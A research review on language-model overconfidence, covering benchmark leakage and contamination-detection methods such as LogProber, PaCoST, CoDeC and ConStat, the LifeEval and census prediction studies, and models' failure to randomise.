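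Two older Qwen models improved by similar amounts, from 0.264 to 0.234 and from 0.231 to 0.210. The paper gives their cutoff as October 2023, before both periods, so the newer questions were probably easier. This difference in difficulty could hide a small effect of memory in Claude Opus 4.1, but not one as large as the 0.13 that Li and colleagues found on Metaculus questions. Models may remember fewer outcomes from Polymarket, where many questions concern minor events. The other three Claude models in the study have listed cutoffs later than 30 June 2025, so some of the questions treated as new may not have been new to them.

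A change in the share of "yes" outcomes can also affect the results. A forecaster who always gives the overall frequency has a Brier score of 0.24 if 40% of the outcomes are "yes", but 0.16 if 20% are. The overconfidence gap can change too. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap on Wu and colleagues' yes-or-no questions about events after its cutoff would be about 16 points if half the claims were true and 33 points if 80% were, with no change in how it answers true claims or false ones.

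Zhang and Stadie found that recency alone can make a model look as if it has memorised outcomes. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the answers. They then split the questions into earlier and later halves. Four of the five models did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to a crowd of forecasters, probably because models know more about the situation shortly after their cutoff than about later periods. They also prove that a study cannot separate this effect from leakage using only forecasts and outcomes, however many questions it includes.

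They propose either looking for a sudden change at the cutoff, since background knowledge should become outdated gradually, or comparing the model with one that has a different cutoff. To test this, they trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, except that news-style documents about past forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. At the artificial cutoff, the score changed by 0.052 in the copy that had seen the outcomes and by 0.012 in the other.

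The leaked outcomes also affected forecasts of later events. Because 83% of them were "no", the copy that had seen them leaned towards "no" on new questions, which worsened its scores on them. Memorised data can therefore distort probabilities on questions whose answers a model has never seen, although Zhang and Stadie measured Brier scores, not overconfidence.

None of the four leading models showed a significant change at its own cutoff when compared with control models. A separate comparison with archived forecasts from related models showed a change of 0.078 for GPT-5.5. The test could miss changes smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. Li and colleagues found changes of 0.13 and 0.17, which are probably too large for recency alone to explain.

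### Where the cutoff really lies

A model may have information about events after its stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

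The cutoff can also vary by subject. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) searched the training text of OLMo 2 for documents from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. The latest was dated 2 November 2022, a year before the model's official cutoff. Events on this subject from the last year before the cutoff may have been almost as new to the model as those after it. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) therefore estimates the cutoff from the model's answers. It sets the cutoff at the last quarter in which the model's accuracy on dated facts stays above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015 to 2020.

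Later training can teach a model facts from after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that the cutoff may cover only the base model's data, while developers collect examples of users' preferences afterwards. The small model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* correctly answered 42% of science questions from after its cutoff, compared with 29% of earlier ones. The paper attributes this to a few facts about companies such as OpenAI and SpaceX that the model had apparently learned in later training.

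It can be unclear whether a question falls after a model's knowledge cutoff. One of Li and colleagues' "post-cutoff" questions asked whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025, but the model's stated cutoff was January 2025, and the model cited a report from 25 November 2024 in its reasoning.

If a model's training data includes some of the supposedly new outcomes, the model will get more of them right, so its measured overconfidence will usually be lower than its overconfidence on truly new events. Such leakage is therefore a poor explanation for the overconfidence found in KalshiBench, even though some of its questions resolved in the same month as the latest stated cutoff.

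### Search results and questions that give away the answer

Web search can reveal an outcome that the model never learned. In Wu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 scored 0.24 out of 1 when predicting the dates of advances after its cutoff without search. Unrestricted search raised the score to 0.75, but search limited to material from before the cutoff raised it only to 0.31.

Date filters on search engines are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, restricting the results to January to September 2024. One result, dated 14 January 2024, mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October. Search engines also rank old pages using information about what later became important. A search for Wuhan restricted to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology,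 which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A question's presence in a test can reveal its answer too. Suppose a researcher in 2025 uses only questions that have already resolved, and one of the questions, written in 2021, asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for similar reasons.

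Many forecasting questions stay open for years, so a model's training data may include prediction-market probabilities for events that were resolved only after its cutoff. The model may repeat these probabilities, which would make it look better calibrated than if it had relied on its own judgement.

### Fewer questions with each new model

Each new model has a later cutoff, so more past events may be in its training data. KalshiBench has 1,531 questions going back to September 2021, but Nel could use only those that resolved in a 46-day period after the latest of the five models' cutoffs. *WorldReasoner* (2026) keeps more questions by applying each model's own cutoff, but the models then answer different questions, so differences in difficulty can affect the comparison.

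A model's release date is a safer boundary than its stated cutoff if the developer does not update the model afterwards, but it leaves even fewer events to test on. A chatbot's instructions can still reveal later facts. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the instructions for Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Collecting forecasts before the events happen, as Prophet Arena does, avoids leaked outcomes, but researchers may have to wait months or years for the answers.

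## Can leaked questions be found and removed from a public test?

When no private questions are available, researchers can try to find and remove the leaked questions in a public test, then measure overconfidence on the rest. Existing methods can often show that a model trained heavily on a test, but they are much worse at identifying individual leaked questions, and any they miss distort the result. In the earlier example, where 40% of the questions had leaked, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 1 point on the leaked questions and 30 points on the clean ones. If a detector found half of the leaked questions and wrongly flagged no clean ones, the gap on the remaining questions would be 23 points.

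The most direct method is to search the training data for the questions, but few developers publish their data, and searches for matching text miss reworded questions. Most methods therefore look for signs of leakage in the model's behaviour. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes one that compares the probability a model gives to the test's questions in their published order with the probability it gives them in shuffled orders. A model that was not trained on the file should give the published order about the same probability as the others, so a clearly higher probability is good evidence of a leak. But this method cannot detect questions that leaked one at a time or in different words.

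### Mistaking confidence for memory

Some detectors use only the model's answers. CDD (contamination detection via output distribution) samples many answers to the same question and flags the question if the answers are very similar. A model that has memorised the answer will repeat it, but so will a model that is confident for another reason. *LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) gives the example of a question that asks for the next character in a long string of repeated 178s. Many models give the right digit with near certainty, although they are very unlikely to have seen that question before.

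Using high confidence to detect memorised questions is circular when the aim is to find the cause of overconfidence. Suppose a model has memorised none of the 100 questions in a test. It gives 95% confidence to 60 of its answers, of which 36 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 40, of which 20 are right. Its mean confidence is 81% and its accuracy is 56%, so it is overconfident by 25 points. A detector that flags answers above 90% confidence as memorised would remove the first 60 questions and leave a gap of 10 points. The researcher would wrongly conclude that leakage had caused most of the overconfidence.

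Yax and colleagues found this problem with MMLU, a public test of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They trained a Qwen2.5 model on 100 of its questions and held out another 100. CDD flagged both groups, even in a control model trained on neither. The answers were single letters, so a confident model would give the same answer almost every time. Some of the flags may have been correct, because Qwen2.5 came out after MMLU and its original training data could have included the answers. CDD did better on programming questions, which have longer answers, but it classified only 63% to 76% of them correctly.

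### Familiarity with the question

LogProber avoids the circularity by ignoring the answer. A model can be certain of an answer without being able to predict the wording of the question, so fluent prediction of that wording is better evidence of memory. The method has three steps:

1. Give the model the question and record the log-probability of each token.
2. Add these up along the question. If the model knows the text by heart, every token after the first few has a probability near 1 and a log-probability near 0, so the running total levels off. If the text is new, the total keeps changing.
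3. Sort the values, measure the area under the resulting curve and take its logarithm, which Yax and colleagues call the Safe Score. A score below 1 suggests a leak. They chose this threshold because it worked in nearly all their experiments.

They first tried it on the seven questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a well-known psychology test that includes a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. An early Llama model had a mean score of −0.40 on the original questions and 2.64 on rewritten versions published after its training. When they trained the model on each rewritten question and its answer 30 times, the mean score fell to −0.83.

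On MMLU and the programming questions, LogProber classified at least 98% of the items correctly after ordinary training, but this training went through 100 copies of each leaked question five times. When Yax and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, so that each pass changed the model less, LogProber found only 13% of the leaked MMLU questions and 1% of the leaked programming questions. A real leak with only a few copies may leave an even fainter trace. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which similar probability-based signals barely separated seen from unseen texts in modern models.

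LogProber also misses leaks in which a model learns only the answer. Developers often fine-tune models to predict answers without training them to predict the questions. When Yax and colleagues did this, accuracy rose but the Safe Score did not reveal the leak. Training on the questions alone produced low Safe Scores but no gain in accuracy. Researchers could use this to test whether familiarity with a question, without its answer, causes overconfidence, by checking whether models are more confident but no more accurate on the questions that LogProber flags.

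### Comparing a model with itself

Another way to avoid the circularity is to compare a model's confidence on two versions of the same question. *PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) does this to test a whole benchmark for leakage. A language model rewords each question without changing its answer. The model under test answers both versions, then judges whether each of its answers is correct. Its confidence is the token probability of "Yes" in that judgement, written c for the original question and c′ for the reworded one.

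A paired t-test then checks whether confidence is higher on the originals:

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the mean of c − c′, s is the standard deviation of these differences and n is the number of pairs. If a model's general overconfidence adds 20 points to both versions, the difference stays the same. The comparison works less well near the top of the scale, because a model that is already 99% confident on the reworded version can be at most one point more confident on the original, however well it has memorised the original.

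To test the method, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model and a Mistral model on the answers to 1,000 questions from a test released after both models. The p-values were 0.00000006 and 0.0002 on these questions, compared with 0.92 and 0.75 on 400 questions left out of the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, neither model showed a significant difference. Another method, which asks models to complete test items, missed the leak in both fine-tuned models and wrongly reported one in both originals.

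Zhang and colleagues applied PaCoST to ten open models and six public tests. Confidence was significantly higher on the original wording in 24 of the 60 combinations, when chance would produce about three. They report p-values, which do not measure how much confidence the original wording added. With 400 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.10, a mean difference of one percentage point would be significant. A rise that small could explain at most one percentage point of overconfidence. Rewording may also have made some questions less clear, which would lower confidence even if they had not leaked, although people checked the quality of the rewordings.

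*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, which varies the text before a question but keeps the question's wording the same. It measures the average log-probability of the question's tokens with and without another question from the same test in front. The added question usually makes the target easier to predict if the test is new to the model, because it shows the test's style and format. If the model has memorised the test, the added question provides little new information and can disrupt recall. The CoDeC score is the share of questions whose log-probability falls when the other question is added. A model's general level of confidence does not affect the score, because only the direction of each change counts.

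Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data are public. It separated the datasets used in training from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 76% for a method that uses only the average log loss. Differences in the kind of text may have made the task easier, because the seen datasets were mostly general collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while the unseen ones included many tests and three books newly added to Project Gutenberg. A fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by training four models on particular datasets, which raised the CoDeC scores for those datasets above 90%.

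Under CoDeC, a score above 80% counts as a warning of a leak, and one below 60% counts as no evidence of one. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used the method to check its own test sets. A high score can also come from an effect of training other than memorisation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, though it could not have memorised them all. OpenAI had trained it so heavily for chat and reasoning that it tended to end the text and start a conversation, and the question CoDeC adds made this worse.

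### Comparing scores with those of other models

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) counts a model as contaminated if it scores higher on a test than its score on a similar reference test would predict. The reference test can be a reworded copy, new questions of the same type, or a different test of the same skill. The method does not use the model's confidence.

Since the reference test may be easier or harder, ConStat runs a group of other models on both tests and fits a curve, H, that converts a reference score into an expected score on the original. The estimated effect of contamination is:

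δ = S − H(S_ref)

S is the model's score on the original test and S_ref is its score on the reference test. In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test, so its expected score on the original is 37%. It scores 72% instead, so δ is 35 points. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the questions and reference models gives a p-value.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on leaks they had created by fine-tuning 61 usable models. With reworded questions as the reference, it detected 89% of the models trained on the original wording. With new questions of the same type, it detected 98% of all the fine-tuned models. Its estimates of how much the leaks raised accuracy closely matched the true effect, measured as the difference in accuracy between the half of the test used in training and the other half (r² = 0.94).

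Using new questions of the same type, ConStat found four significant effects among 20 well-known models. The largest was 8 points, for Mistral 7B on the school mathematics test GSM8K, and Llama 3 70B gained nearly 7 points on a science test. If these models are equally confident on new questions, their inflated scores make them look 3 to 8 points less overconfident on the public tests than they are. The estimates may be too low, because ConStat measures contamination relative to other models, some of which may have been trained on the same tests.

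A different reference test can also give misleading results. Phi-2 scored 36 points more than expected on GSM8K when the reference was a multiple-choice mathematics test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect this happened because the model could write out its reasoning on GSM8K but had to answer immediately on the reference test.

None of the 20 models did significantly worse than expected on reworded questions, although Zhang and colleagues often found lower confidence on reworded questions in similar models. Familiar wording may therefore raise confidence more than accuracy, which would mean that memory contributes to overconfidence. But the results may also differ because ConStat, unlike PaCoST, corrects for rewordings that make a question harder for every model. Measuring confidence and accuracy on the same original and reworded questions, with a group of reference models, would help separate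 these explanations.

The four methods differ in what they require and in whether they can identify individual questions.

| Method | Needed from the model | Other material | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogProber | Token probabilities of the question | None | Single questions |
| PaCoST | Token probability of "Yes" | Reworded questions | Whole tests |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities of the question | Other questions from the same test | Whole tests |
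| ConStat | Answers only | A reference test and reference models | Whole tests |

Of the four methods, only LogProber can be used to remove leaked questions one by one. CoDeC could not do this even if it scored each question, because when Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on part of MMLU, the score was also high for MMLU questions the model had not seen. ConStat is the only method that works on closed models that don't provide token probabilities.

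### Rewording MMLU

Newer models are usually both more capable and more exposed to old tests, so comparisons between old and new models mix the two effects. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) avoids this by comparing the original and reworded versions of each question within the same model.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, on 100 MMLU questions and two variants of each, written by GPT-4o. One variant paraphrased the question, and the other replaced the names of key people or things with indirect descriptions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

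Individual results differed widely from the averages. On the paraphrases, Llama and Qwen lost nearly 14 points each, while GPT-4o gained 9, perhaps because it had written them. An indirect description can make a question harder even for a model that has never seen the original. The largest drops were in law and ethics, at about 20 points each, but there were only about 17 questions per subject.

The figures are also inconsistent. Accuracy falls by 7 points between the original and indirect versions when averaged over models, but by 11.5 when averaged over subjects. These averages should be close, because the subjects had about the same number of questions. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, little better than guessing among four options. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorisation, but a fault in how they collected its answers would be a simpler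 explanation.

The study measured accuracy but not confidence, so it cannot show whether familiar wording makes models overconfident. As with private questions, familiarity would be a plausible cause only if confidence fell more than accuracy on the paraphrases.

Two other experiments in the same paper show that the number of questions flagged depends heavily on the detection method. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged the 13.8% whose wording and correct answer both appeared in the results. They then hid either a word in each question or one of its wrong options and asked the models to restore it. This flagged 72.5% of the 513 questions on average. Removing the flagged questions would leave about 442 under the first method and 141 under the second. Neither figure measures memorisation directly, since a question can be online without being in a model's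 memory, and a fluent reader can often guess a missing word from context.

### False alarms and missed leaks

A model can sometimes guess the rest of a question it has never seen, which makes the question look leaked when it isn't. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study gave seven open models the first part of a mathematics problem and checked whether they continued it word for word. Thirty of the problems came from a February 2026 competition, after all the models' training. The models completed 6.2% of these new problems exactly when given the first 80% of the text, and none when given only 60%. Such problems often end with a short request to find a sum like m + n, which a model can predict without having seen it.

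On the older public test MATH-500, even the 60% version's results depended on how many words remained when close matches counted. For one Qwen2.5 model, it flagged 31.5% of the problems with eight or fewer words remaining, but 5.5% of those with at least 25. Anand therefore compared each model with models from other families and counted only completions that those models did not also get mostly right. This cut the share of problems flagged for the Qwen2.5 model from 22.6% to 11.4%, and reduced the share almost to zero for most of the other models tested.

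The test can also miss leaks. Earlier work found that a Qwen2.5 mathematics model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each problem. DeepSeek trained that model further to make a reasoning model, which could recall almost nothing beyond what models from other families could also complete. The further training may have removed the ability to recite the problems but not the advantage of having seen them. Anand recommends treating a negative result as weak evidence that there was no leak, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises researchers to report false alarms and the data they used to calibrate their detector.

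### Screening for memorised life tables

LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, is an example of screening for leakage and then measuring overconfidence again. In a typical question, the model guesses the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25. It also states the probability that its guess is within a given range of the truth (1, 5, 10 or 20 years). The 808 questions vary the person's sex, the minimum age and this range.

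The true probability comes from life tables published by the US Social Security Administration. If the model guesses age g with a range of r years, it is:

P = Σᵢ Sᵢ · qᵢ, for i from g − r to g + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that a person of the given sex and minimum age reaches age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies before their next birthday. If 3% of such men die at each age from 73 to 83, a guess of 78 has a 33% chance of being within five years. A model that gives this guess a 35% chance is almost perfectly calibrated. Even the best guesses would have an average chance of only 56.8%, because nobody can know when a particular person will die.

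The models' confidence rose too little as the range widened. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Ten of the eleven models had average true probabilities between 53% and 55%, so their guesses were about equally good. The large differences in their overconfidence therefore come almost entirely from the confidence they stated.

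To check whether the models had memorised these public tables, Michael and colleagues first searched the models' written reasoning for terms linked to the tables, which flagged 75.6% of the 8,261 responses. Many of these mentioned life expectancy only in general terms, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each response showed knowledge of specific table values. It found strong evidence in 1,846 responses, weak evidence in 2,225 and none in 4,188. In the responses with no evidence, the models were still overconfident on the hardest questions.

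The table shows seven of the models. The slope is how much overconfidence grows with difficulty, where difficulty is 100% minus the best achievable probability. For a model whose guesses are close to the best possible, a slope of 1 means its confidence does not change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 means its confidence falls exactly as much as it should. "Kept" refers to the responses, out of 751 per model, that show no evidence of table knowledge.

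| Model | Strong evidence (%) | Kept | Confidence / probability, all (%) | Slope, all | Confidence / probability, kept (%) | Slope, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0 | 731 | 79.8 / 53.0 | 1.00 | 79.7 / 52.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 706 | 59.8 / 54.5 | 0.60 | 59.6 / 54.5 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1 | 692 | 53.1 / 54.5 | 0.18 | 52.7 / 54.3 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.5 | 238 | 72.0 / 53.5 | 0.87 | 74.1 / 66.3 | 0.88 |
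| OpenAI o3 | 50.1 | 36 | 54.1 / 54.2 | 0.19 | 45.7 / 42.1 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 45 | 57.2 / 54.4 | 0.05 | 47.7 / 46.7 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0 | 35 | 53.4 / 53.8 | 0.09 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 0.08 |

The result is less general than the total of 4,188 suggests. About two thirds of the kept responses come from Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely showed any table knowledge. Screening removed only 20 of Haiku's responses, so it could hardly have changed that model's overconfidence. The last three models in the table together supply fewer than 3% of the kept responses. The rise in o3's slope, for example, is based on 36 responses and may be due to chance.

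The kept questions also differ in difficulty from the removed ones. After screening, Llama 3.1 70B's overconfidence fell from 18.5 points to 7.8, but its average probability of being right rose by nearly 13 points, so the kept questions were probably easier. With a slope of 0.87, that change in difficulty alone would reduce overconfidence by about 11 points, almost exactly the fall observed. The fall therefore may not mean that memorised tables had caused more than half of the overconfidence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the kept questions were harder. Michael and colleagues also compared responses with the same range, which removes part of this problem, but difficulty still varies with the minimum age.

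The judge saw only the written reasoning, and a model can use remembered figures without mentioning them, as in the forecasting study where nearly all the reasoning passed a similar check. Some of the 4,188 responses may therefore have relied on the tables. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also assessed its own responses along with those of the other models.

Undetected table knowledge is still an unlikely cause of the overconfidence. A model that remembered the tables could work out that a guess is rarely within one year of the truth, so the knowledge should improve its calibration. The models that showed the strongest evidence of table knowledge were among the best calibrated. They were also reasoning models, which may be why they were well calibrated, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 did nearly as well with almost no sign of table knowledge. Claude Haiku 3 was overconfident by 27 points and showed no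 strong evidence of table knowledge.

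## What do models do when the right answer is itself a probability?

Another way to limit the effect of leaked answers is to ask about cases where the known facts do not determine the outcome. If 60% of people with a certain age, occupation and working hours earn more than $50,000, the best forecast for each of them is 60%, and the description has no single answer for a model to memorise.

When an outcome is very uncertain, a good forecaster must often give a probability near the middle, as in LifeEval, the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues. If models give extreme probabilities only because they recall answers, extreme probabilities should be rare on such tasks.

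### Predicting income from ten facts

Cruz and colleagues drew 160,000 people at random from the 2018 American Community Survey. They gave each model ten facts about a person, including age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and place of birth. They specified in the prompt that the survey covered US residents in 2018, because the same score cannot be calibrated for every population. The model then chose A or B to indicate whether the person's income was below or above $50,000. About 37% of the people earned more than that.

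The 17 models, all since superseded, were GPT-4o mini, eight base models and the instruction-tuned versions of those eight. The base models' scores clustered around 0.5, while the tuned models' scores were often near 0 or 1. Tuning therefore tended to replace underconfidence with overconfidence.

The base version of Llama 3 70B predicted correctly for about 70% of people with a mean confidence of about 63%, so it was underconfident by 7 points. The tuned version predicted correctly for about 69% with a mean confidence of about 91%, so it was overconfident by 22 points. Both versions ranked people equally well, with an AUC of 0.86, but tuning raised the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.27, which is worse than the 0.23 a forecaster would get by giving everyone a 37% chance.

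The effect was less clear in other pairs. On the income task, tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) in six of the eight pairs. Cruz and colleagues also tested predictions of employment, moving house, public health insurance and long commutes. Across all five tasks, tuning raised ECE in 29 of 40 comparisons. Base models were often badly calibrated too, so tuning could lower a model's ECE while making its scores more extreme.

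### Adding facts two at a time

If a model responds properly to outcome uncertainty, its scores should spread out as it learns more about each person. Cruz and colleagues tested this with both versions of Mixtral 8x7B. They first gave the models only place of birth and race, which predict income poorly, and then added two facts at a time until the models had all ten.

Both versions gave less extreme scores when they had fewer facts, but the tuned model's scores were far more spread out throughout the experiment. Their standard deviation ranged from 0.16 to 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base model.

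The Brier score decomposition gives a rough idea of the right spread. A calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero, so the variance of its forecasts equals its resolution:

Var(p) = RES = UNC − BS

Cruz and colleagues' conventional statistical model was well calibrated and had a Brier score of 0.13. The uncertainty term was 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23, so the variance of the model's forecasts was about 0.23 − 0.13 = 0.10 and their standard deviation about 0.32. Good forecasts based on all ten facts should therefore vary widely. The base model's scores varied far too little. The tuned model's spread, at the top of its range, was 0.41, which is too wide even for a forecaster that uses the facts as well as the conventional model did.

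### A letter or a number

Cruz and colleagues also asked for the probability directly: "What is the probability that this person's yearly income is above $50,000?" They started the answer with "0." and took the most probable digit at each of the next two steps. This change cut GPT-4o mini's ECE from 0.24 to 0.05 and its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.16.

The table compares the two methods for some of the models on the income task.

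| Model | ECE, letter | ECE, number | AUC, letter | AUC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
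| Yi 34B, tuned | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Asking for a number lowered ECE in eight of the nine tuned models but in only five of the eight base models. It also reversed the earlier pattern, making the base models more overconfident than the tuned models, which had little overall bias. Ranking usually became slightly worse, probably because the models used only a few different numbers and so gave many people the same score.

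These results suggest that much of the polarisation comes from how researchers extract a probability from the model. The probability of the letter B measures how likely the model is to choose B. Suppose B means that a person earns above $50,000. Someone who thinks the chance of that is 60% should choose B every time to be right as often as possible. A letter probability near 1 may therefore reflect a firm choice between two answers rather than near-certainty about the person's income.

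However, the letter probabilities carried more information than a choice between answers. The tuned Llama 3 70B ranked people as accurately as its base version did, which would have been unlikely if it had given everyone a score of exactly 0 or 1.

Changing the question did not remove all the miscalibration either. The tuned Llama 3 70B had an ECE of 0.25 even when it gave numbers. GPT-4o mini also improved much less on two other tasks, with its ECE falling from 0.28 to 0.23 for employment and from 0.26 to 0.22 for moving house.

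Newer models can give well-calibrated numbers. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimated success rates on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, predicting each held-out result. The estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had calibration errors between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. Each estimate averaged five replies in which the model played different experts, and averaging may have removed some extreme values. The models also did not have to commit to a yes or no before giving a rate.

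### Beyond the census

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) used the software from the census study to test four tuned models on 31 datasets, covering subjects such as medicine, finance and taxi rides. They used letter probabilities and one main task per dataset. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, so poor calibration was not limited to census questions.

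On many tasks, though, a model's scores were too high for nearly everyone or too low for nearly everyone. This kind of error can make a model overconfident about some people and underconfident about others. Suppose a model overestimates every patient's risk of a disease by 30 points. It gives a patient with a true risk of 60% a score of 90%, so it is overconfident that this patient has the disease. It gives a patient with a true risk of 10% a score of 40%, so it is only 60% confident in "no disease" when it should be 90% confident.

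Ren and colleagues conclude that the models often identify which facts matter but wrongly estimate how common the outcome is. Polarisation alone would not produce this pattern, because it pushes high scores up and low scores down.

Extreme scores were also informative, since a model's scores tended to be more spread out on tasks where it ranked people well. The researchers created 285 more tasks by hiding other columns of the datasets and asking the models to predict them. GPT-4o mini had an average AUC of 0.72 over all 316 tasks, and 0.84 on those where its scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4. However, the base version of Llama 3 70B ranked people well with scores close to 0.5, so good ranking does not require a wide spread.

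### Marbles and coins

A simpler test puts the correct probability in the question. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) gave models sentences about someone taking a marble blindly from a bag, and measured the probability of each colour as the next word. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, red should get just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

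Across 165,000 marble problems, GPT-4o's probabilities were off by about 28 percentage points on average. Always giving the more common colour 100% would have been off by about 33 points, and always giving it 70% would have been off by about 11. None of the 12 tuned models did better than the 70% rule.

Irrelevant details also changed the answers. When the sentence mentioned purple before white, GPT-4o mini put most of the probability on purple in all 100 test cases, however many there were of each colour. When white came first, it favoured the more numerous colour in 99 of 100 cases.

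Kensho's follow-up, *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), tested newer models on 10,000 new examples each. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, GPT-5.1 did so less consistently, and GPT-4.1 mini almost always favoured the colour mentioned first. The probabilities still clustered near 0 and 1, and no newer model was better calibrated than GPT-4o. OpenAI provides token probabilities for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only with reasoning switched off, so these results may not apply to the models as people normally use them.

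In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and counted the answers over 100 separate runs. When the requested probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only twice. All eight models they tested switched abruptly from almost always answering "0" to almost always answering "1" as the requested probability passed 50%. Raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum, which makes less likely tokens more common, made almost no difference.

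This rule can override a model's bias towards particular words. When asked to choose "sun" or "moon" with equal probability, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" 98% of the time, averaged over both orders of the two words. When Yang and Zhang lowered the requested probability of "sun" to 49%, the model never chose "sun", even when it was listed first.

Asking for ten answers in one reply brought the average closer to the target, but the answers were too regular. If "1" has a probability of 15%, ten independent draws should contain exactly one "1" about 35% of the time and three or more about 18% of the time. Most models produced exactly one "1" far too often. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) likewise argues that when models appear to succeed at producing many random values, they do so by adjusting to the values they have already written.

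### Failing to randomise is not the same as holding a wrong belief

A model may represent the odds correctly even if it always answers "0" when it should do so only 51% of the time. Yang and Zhang gave five models a genetics problem in which a sequence fragment matched two genes equally well. Earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. All five models worked out that they should choose A 40% of the time, but then almost never chose it. In Jang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o also described a distribution correctly but did not follow it.

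Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same problem in newer Gemini models. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose one of four computer servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 runs, it chose server C 70% of the time and server D 0.1% of the time. An attacker who noticed this could attack server D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if each server were equally likely to be inspected.

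When Gu and colleagues supplied random numbers between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could convert them into evenly distributed digits from 0 to 9. These models could interpret the distribution and do the calculation, but had no reliable source of randomness of their own.

The base models came much closer to an even distribution. When asked for a random digit without reasoning first, the tuned Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on a single digit, while its base version gave each digit between 5% and 14%. The income scores of tuned and base models differed in a similar way.

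Training can reduce language models' failure to randomise. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 tuned models to draw numbers from 24 types of mathematical distribution. On 12 types left out of training, the distance between the models' samples and the correct distribution typically fell to between a quarter and a half of its original size, but some models became worse at arithmetic.

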